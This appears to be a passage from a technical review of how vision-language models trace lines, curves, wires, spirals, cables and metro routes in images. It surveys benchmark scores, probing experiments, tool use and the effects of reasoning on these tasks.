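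| Model | Pairing endpoints, all images | Pairing endpoints, 6–7 curves | Photographs, no tools | Photographs, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.9% | 50.0% | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2% | 30.0% | 1 of 25 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.1% | 3.3% | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not tested | Not tested | 2 of 25 | Not tested |

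GPT-5.5's score on six or seven curves is strong evidence that it uses the curves, because there are more than 10,000 ways to pair the ends of six curves. Gemini's score partly reflects answers that ran too long, since it hit the length limit on 77 images. If none of those answers counted as correct, it was right on about 73% of the rest. Shao and colleagues list these models separately from agents that use image tools, so the models probably answered without such tools.

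Three people each solved all 25 tracing items on the photographs, so the images are clear enough to trace. No model solved any of the 15 items that involve following a curve. On the tasks that require an ordered list, models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. Models failed earlier here than in TraversalBench, where even the weaker models usually got the first few shapes right.

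Realistic textures could explain some of this difference, and so could the paths between labelled points, which wind here but are straight in TraversalBench. Testing the models on the original drawings would show how much the textures matter. With five images per task, the accuracy estimates are rough.

*Seeing the Invisible* (2026) tests whether models can judge from a scene's geometry if a radio signal has a valid path. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did fairly well, answering correctly in 79.2% of cases with a valid path and 74.1% of cases without one. Most other models gave nearly the same answer every time. The task is related to path tracing, but it tests geometry rather than the ability to follow a drawn line.

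### What training adds

Some of the failures depend on training. In *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated images of three to five tangled curves joining lettered boxes and asked models which box connects to a given one. Without further training, five open models scored between 14.3% and 16.0%, about the same as guessing. The researchers made this test set because 206 of the 210 images in an earlier one were redrawn versions of training images.

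They then trained two models on images and answers alone, mixed with data for other visual tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at chance (13.9%), while the newer Qwen3.5-9B reached 71.8%, so the older model's failure does not reflect a general limit of vision-language models.

Liu and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-VL to mark the target curve before answering. In one pass, the model predicts which small cells of the image the curve covers. A small added network turns these predictions into features like those the vision encoder would produce for a drawn line, which the model receives as input alongside the image. This raised accuracy to 50.3%. With perfect marks, the model scored 99.8%, so nearly all its errors came from finding the curve rather than reading off the box.

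The marks may account for only a small part of the improvement, since a version trained on the curve's position but given no marks when answering reached 46.0%. Training on the position of the correct curve apparently helped much more than training on the right answer alone.

Shao and colleagues' own model offers a partial test of unstable grounding. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to retrieve features from parts of the image while writing out its reasoning. It paired all the endpoints correctly in 72.5% of images, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on the same examples that could not retrieve features. In a setting that allowed more features per request, replacing all the retrieved features with features from elsewhere in the image reduced accuracy from 59.4% to 2.8%.

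This supports the idea that returning to the image helps a model trace. But the retrieved features came from an enlarged copy of the image, and training also taught the model which patches were relevant. Either could explain some of the gain.

### Crops, code and generated images

Image tools can do part of the integration outside the network. If a model crops the image around one crossing, chooses a branch and then crops around the next, it never has to combine distant regions in a single view. Code can even trace the line itself. A correct answer then shows that the network and its tools can solve the task together, but not that the network can solve it alone.

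Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 25 tracing items directly, but solved 10 when it could write and run its own code. This increase is not evidence that the network combines distant parts of the image better.

Code did not help GPT-5.5, which solved one item with or without it. Zhang and colleagues give examples of how such programs fail. One tracing program jumped to another strand at a crossing and stopped early. Another treated a shadowed hedge as an open corridor and connected the wrong entrances of a maze. In both cases, the model accepted the result, although the error was visible in the image the program had produced. Low accuracy with tools can therefore come from a poor program, a failure to check its output, or both.

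Some systems generate a new image instead. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) describes a strategy in which a model requests an image with one path in red and all the others faded, then reads off where the red path ends. The image generator must then do the tracing. *TRACE* (2026) tested Nano Banana Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on recolouring each cable in photographs. Both often lost parts of cables or added new ones, and neither traced reliably through crossings or dense clutter.

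## Vision-language models following a single line past its neighbours

Hong and colleagues tested whether models can follow a line that has others nearby but doesn't cross them. They left out crossings, which had caused the most trouble in the tests by Petrova and colleagues. They posted the study in May 2026 and later revised it, adding more images, a new way of sorting errors, and linear probes.

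### Wires that never cross

Hong and colleagues started from Berman and Deng's wiring diagrams, but drew every wire in the same colour and kept the wires from crossing or overlapping. Coloured dots mark each wire at regular intervals. Given a port number, the model must list the dots on the wire from that port in order and name the component at the far end. An answer with any mistake is scored as wrong. Each model was tested three times on 354 wires in 50 diagrams.

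| Model | Wires fully correct | Errors that were jumps to another wire | Errors with a wrong first dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 42% | 19% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.5% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 54% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.4% | 46% | 35% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.6% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.5% | 42% | 41% |

An error counts as a jump if the model starts correctly, then names a dot on another wire close to its last correct position, and either follows that wire for at least two dots or names the component at its end.

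In the first version of the paper, jumps to a neighbouring wire made up 71 to 98% of errors. The revision counts wrong first dots separately, since a model that never started on the right wire can't jump off it. Jumps make up 52 to 76% of the remaining errors. Jumping is therefore the most common way to lose a wire, but many errors happen before tracing begins, some possibly because the model misreads a port number.

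### A spiral that runs beside itself

In the second task, each image contains only a spiral with eight dots, each in a different colour, and the model must list the colours from the start of the line to its end. A random guess has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being correct. The line has the same length and width in every image, but makes 1.4 to 1.8 turns in the loosest spirals and 2.2 to 2.7 in the tightest.

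| | Loose | Medium | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.3% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 0% | 0% |

The human results come from ten people, who each traced 50 spirals per level with a limit of 20 seconds per image. People trace more slowly when a competing curve is near, but in this test they almost never lost the line.

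Fitting more turns into a spiral of the same line length brings the turns closer together, but it also makes the line bend more sharply. The spirals alone therefore can't show that the neighbouring turns cause the errors.

The models also lose the line at an uneven rate. On medium spirals, Qwen3-VL-235B got the first four dots right in 67% of images but the first five in only 15%. GLM-4.6V fell from 69% to 17% at the same point. Accuracy fell little after that for either model, partly because few colours were left to choose from. Four dots fill about one turn of a medium spiral, so the fifth lies roughly beside the first. Perhaps the models treat the first turn as a closed ring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described one spiral as two circles in its written reasoning.

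In five of the six models, 62 to 80% of errors on tight spirals were jumps from the last correct dot to the one beside it on a neighbouring turn. A random choice among the wrong dots not yet listed would land there perhaps a quarter of the time. Only about 6% of errors by Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, were jumps, and most of the rest fit none of the named categories. Hong and colleagues call the jump the dominant error, which on this task is true of the other five models but not of Gemini 3 Flash.

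The errors are systematic. When a model got the same spiral wrong in two runs, it gave exactly the same wrong list 42 to 74% of the time. Doubling the image resolution noticeably changed only Kimi-K3's score, which rose from 8.7% to 16.0% on tight spirals.

### Straight lines with neighbours

To separate the effect of neighbours from that of curvature, the researchers drew a straight line with four coloured dots, either alone or beside one or two parallel lines with their own dots. They gave these images to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model whose internal activity they could record. It listed the dots correctly in 100% of images with no neighbour, 98% with one and 28% with two.

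With two neighbours, a model that picked one of the three lines at random and read its dots correctly would be right 33% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly worse, although it named the first dot correctly in 64% of images. At each later dot, about a quarter of the lists that were still correct went wrong. The model therefore had trouble both selecting the line and staying on it. InternVL3.5-8B, from another model family, named the first dot correctly in 94% of images but the full list in only 33%.

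Extra clutter does not explain the drop. When Hong and colleagues kept all the neighbouring dots but erased the lines through them, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99% of the time. Black or coloured shapes in the same places did not lower its accuracy either. They conclude that a neighbour disrupts tracing only if it forms a path that the model could also follow. This is plausible, but erasing the lines also leaves only the correct dots with a line through them, so a model can pick them out without tracing.

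Another experiment varied how much the neighbours looked like the queried line. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.7% when the neighbours differed in both shape and direction, but 76.7% in the hardest condition, where they ran parallel to the queried line and contained an identical middle segment. InternVL3.5-8B's score fell from 86.8% to 50.5% between the same two conditions.

The researchers then covered single dots in the hardest condition. Covering the competing dot on a neighbouring line raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 76.5% to 90.0%, while covering a random empty patch had no effect. Covering the competing dot did not help when the neighbours looked different. Together, these results are good causal evidence that similar neighbours cause the model to stray from the line. Covering a dot on the queried line lowered accuracy to 2.0%, but that result is not very informative because the answer has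 to include the covered dot's colour.

### What the encoder holds about the next dot

Hong and colleagues trained their two linear probes, one for the colour of the current dot and one for the colour of the next, at each of eight of the 27 blocks in Qwen3-VL-8B's vision encoder. Each probe received the average activity of the 3-by-3 group of patches around a dot. The researchers tested each probe only on images that were not in its training set.

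With eight possible colours, random guessing would get the current dot's colour right 12.5% of the time. Colours never repeat along a line, so the next dot has only seven possible colours, and guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The table shows results from block 24, where the next-dot probe did best.

| Beside the queried line | Whole list correct | Current-dot probe | Next-dot probe |
|---|---|---|---|
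| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| Black shapes | 99% | 100% | 55.6% |
| One parallel line | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Coloured dots without lines | 99% | 100% | 46.6% |
| Two parallel lines | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |

The encoder thus keeps the colour of each dot perfectly, but its information about where the line continues becomes harder to read as neighbours are added. About half of the fall from 57.0% to 36.6% comes from the extra coloured dots, and the rest from the lines that join them. InternVL3.5-8B showed the same general pattern.

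The next-dot signal is even weaker at the input to the language model, where it is 41.1%, 34.0% and 25.3% for zero, one and two neighbouring lines. These values are not strictly comparable with the encoder's, because the probe at the language model's input received one merged image token per dot instead of a 3-by-3 group of patches.

### Attention and similarity margins

In the experiment with similar neighbours, the researchers used two other measures. Both start from the second dot on the queried line and compare the correct next dot with a competing dot on a neighbouring line:

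attention margin = attention to next dot − attention to competing dot

similarity margin = cos(current, next) − cos(current, competing)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the model's activity at two dots, where the activity at each dot is a list of numbers. It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A positive margin favours the correct dot. Both margins were lowest when the neighbours shared a segment with the queried line. In those cases, the similarity margin was often negative in both the encoder and the language model.

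The chance level of the similarity margin is below zero, so a negative margin does not by itself show that the model has linked the current dot to the wrong line. There are two neighbouring lines, and the margin uses whichever competing dot is more similar to the current dot. If the current dot has a similarity of 0.5 to the next dot, 0.6 to one competitor and 0.3 to the other, the margin is −0.1, even though the next dot is more similar than the competitors are on average. If all three similarities varied at random, the margin would be negative about two thirds of the time.

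Similar activity for two dots also does not necessarily mean that the model treats them as connected. The first version describes a set-up in which the competing dot was red, like the current one, while the correct next dot was green. Any good encoder should produce similar activity for two red dots on identical pieces of line. The change in the margins between conditions is therefore more informative than their sign, though even that change could partly reflect how alike the dots look.

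### What the probes leave open

With a single line, Qwen3-VL-8B listed the dots perfectly, yet the probe recovered the next colour only 57% of the time. The model must therefore get the next colour in some way that the probe misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that low probe accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure from language models more accurately than comparable linear probes. The next-dot probe also had only 960 training examples per split, so more data might have raised its accuracy. The encoder may also store the connection in the patches between the dots, which the probe did not read. Some pretrained vision transformers have heads that link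 neighbouring patches along a contour.

The language model could also do much of the tracing itself. After writing "red", it could look up the red dot in the image and search along the line for the next one. Probes on the image tokens would miss this search if it took place where the model writes its answer. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tested three vision-language models based on CLIP, though not on tracing. When the context in the encoder's features was limited, the language model could largely recover the lost performance.

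*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites experiments in which removing probed information from a model showed that probe accuracy need not match how important the information is for the task. Hong and colleagues' controls contain a similar mismatch. The next-dot probe reached 48.4% with one parallel line and 46.6% with unconnected dots, a loss of about 10 points, yet the model remained almost perfect in both cases. With two parallel lines, a further loss of about 10 points coincided with a collapse in the model's accuracy. Either the model needs some minimum amount of this information, or the second parallel line causes the collapse in some other way.

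Studies of other tasks mostly attribute errors to how the language model uses the image. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated that the LLaVA model had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4% of its errors, and a Qwen model in 70.0%. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that probes on the encoders of two small models solved two simple geometry tasks at least 99.47% of the time, so the models' failures on those tasks arose after encoding. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models fail to use visual details they can't name, even when their internal activity still contains those details.

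Path tracing may differ from what Veikherman and colleagues studied, since they looked for attributes such as an object's colour, material or shape. The current-dot probe also finds colour perfectly, but information about which dot comes next, a relation between two places, weakens in the encoder. The encoder is therefore a likely bottleneck, though this evidence doesn't prove it. A more direct test would take the encoder's activity for the queried line from an image without neighbours and insert it into the same image with two neighbours. If the model then listed the dots correctly, the loss in the encoder would be a cause of its errors.

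### Larger models and explicit instructions

A bigger encoder did not noticeably improve the next-dot probe. Hong and colleagues compared encoders with 302 and 411 million parameters from the Qwen3-VL family, and with 151 and 545 million from the Gemma 4 family. The probe lost accuracy near other lines in all four. The range of sizes is narrow, however, as even the two Gemma encoders differ in size by only a factor of 3.6.

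Increasing the size of the whole model from 2 to 235 billion parameters within the Qwen3-VL family also improved performance on the spirals only modestly, and hardly at all on tight ones. This comparison mostly tests the effect of a larger language model, because the 8-billion and 235-billion versions have encoders of the same depth and width. It can't rule out that a much larger encoder would help.

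Next, the models received human-written instructions to start at the marked point, move to the dot joined to it by a visible line, ignore dots that are merely close or similar, and repeat. Each model also wrote three procedures of its own. These were mostly sensible and close to the human version, so the models could describe the task correctly, but they had more trouble following the instructions. GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on tight spirals with the standard prompt, 71.0% with the human instructions, and between 51.0% and 75.0% with its own.

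Kimi-K3 benefited from the human instructions, although Hong and colleagues conclude that instructions bring no substantial gains. Its accuracy rose from 87.5% to 96.5% on loose spirals, from 67.0% to 80.5% on medium ones and from 19.5% to 29.0% on tight ones. With 200 images per level, gains at all three levels are unlikely to be due to chance. Even with the instructions, the model remained far below human accuracy on tight spirals.

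### Reasoning at length

The models in the comparison of prompts reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on tight spirals by 55.5 percentage points, but the model used an average of 3,443 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) on them, nearly seven times the 501 it used on loose ones. The two accuracy columns in the table come from different sets of spirals, so the differences between them are only approximate.

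| Model | Tight, without reasoning | Tight, with reasoning | Tokens, loose | Tokens, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 72.5% | 501 | 3,443 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.3% | 68.0% | 557 | 1,337 |
| Kimi-K3 | 8.7% | 19.5% | 2,565 | 4,631 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0% | 1.0% | 657 | 1,311 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 390 | 537 |
| GLM-4.6V | 1.0% | 0% | 477 | 854 |

The models' written reasoning usually follows the line from dot to dot on loose spirals, but often uses geometry on tight ones. GPT-5.4 sorts the dots into inner, middle and outer rings, and Kimi-K3 estimates coordinates and orders the dots by their distance from the centre. These methods can give the right answer without tracing the line, because a spiral moves steadily outwards, but they would fail on a line that wanders. GPT-5.4's gain is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps it follow a line.

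The researchers measured this shift by counting words such as "inner ring" and "radius" in each reasoning text. The counts rose with density in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they are less convincing than the quoted examples. They are totals per answer, so longer texts would contain more such words even if the strategy stayed the same. For GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also had only summaries of the reasoning.

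These remedies leave a model's weights unchanged. Training can help, as it did for Liu and colleagues' curve-marking model. When they removed the marks while the trained model was answering, its performance fell to about the baseline level. This drop is causal evidence that the model relied on the marks, a kind of evidence that Hong and colleagues' probes don't provide.

### Tangled cables and metro maps

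Hong and colleagues also used 24 photographs of tangled cables from a robotics dataset called HANDLOOM. They placed 30 coloured dots along each cable and asked reasoning models to list the dots in order from one end to the other. The models often began correctly, but the share of lists still free of errors fell steadily as the lists went on. Kimi-K3 reached the 5,000-token limit without giving an answer.

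Cables cross, so the researchers looked separately at stretches away from any crossing. They searched each model's list for at least three colours in a row that matched such a stretch, then checked which colours came next. The models often jumped to a neighbouring piece of cable. These examples are only illustrative, because with eight colours, a random list of 30 would match a stretch of five dots roughly a third of the time, so some of the apparent jumps may start from an accidental match.

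In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the reasoning version of the model probed earlier, attention from a dot often went to nearby cable segments as well as to the correct next dot. The measure compares the next dot with the three competitors that receive the most attention, which biases the result towards the competitors.

Some of the metro maps come from real cities and others from image generators. A model receives the colour of a line and a starting station, and must list the stations in order. Of 50 questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 30 correctly, GPT-5.4 29, Kimi-K3 28, Claude Sonnet 4.5 16, Qwen3-VL-235B 9 and GLM-4.6V 6. The sample is too small to rank the first three. The scores also depend on more than tracing, since a model has to read the station names and may already know the order of stations on a real line.

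Every model wrote more on the questions it got wrong. GPT-5.4 averaged 793 tokens for correct answers and 2,528 for wrong ones, probably because harder questions lead to both more text and more errors. On one synthetic map, four of the six models went to the same wrong station first, and none of their later checks corrected it. GPT-5.4 described the same wrong step but then rechecked that part of the loop and found the right route.
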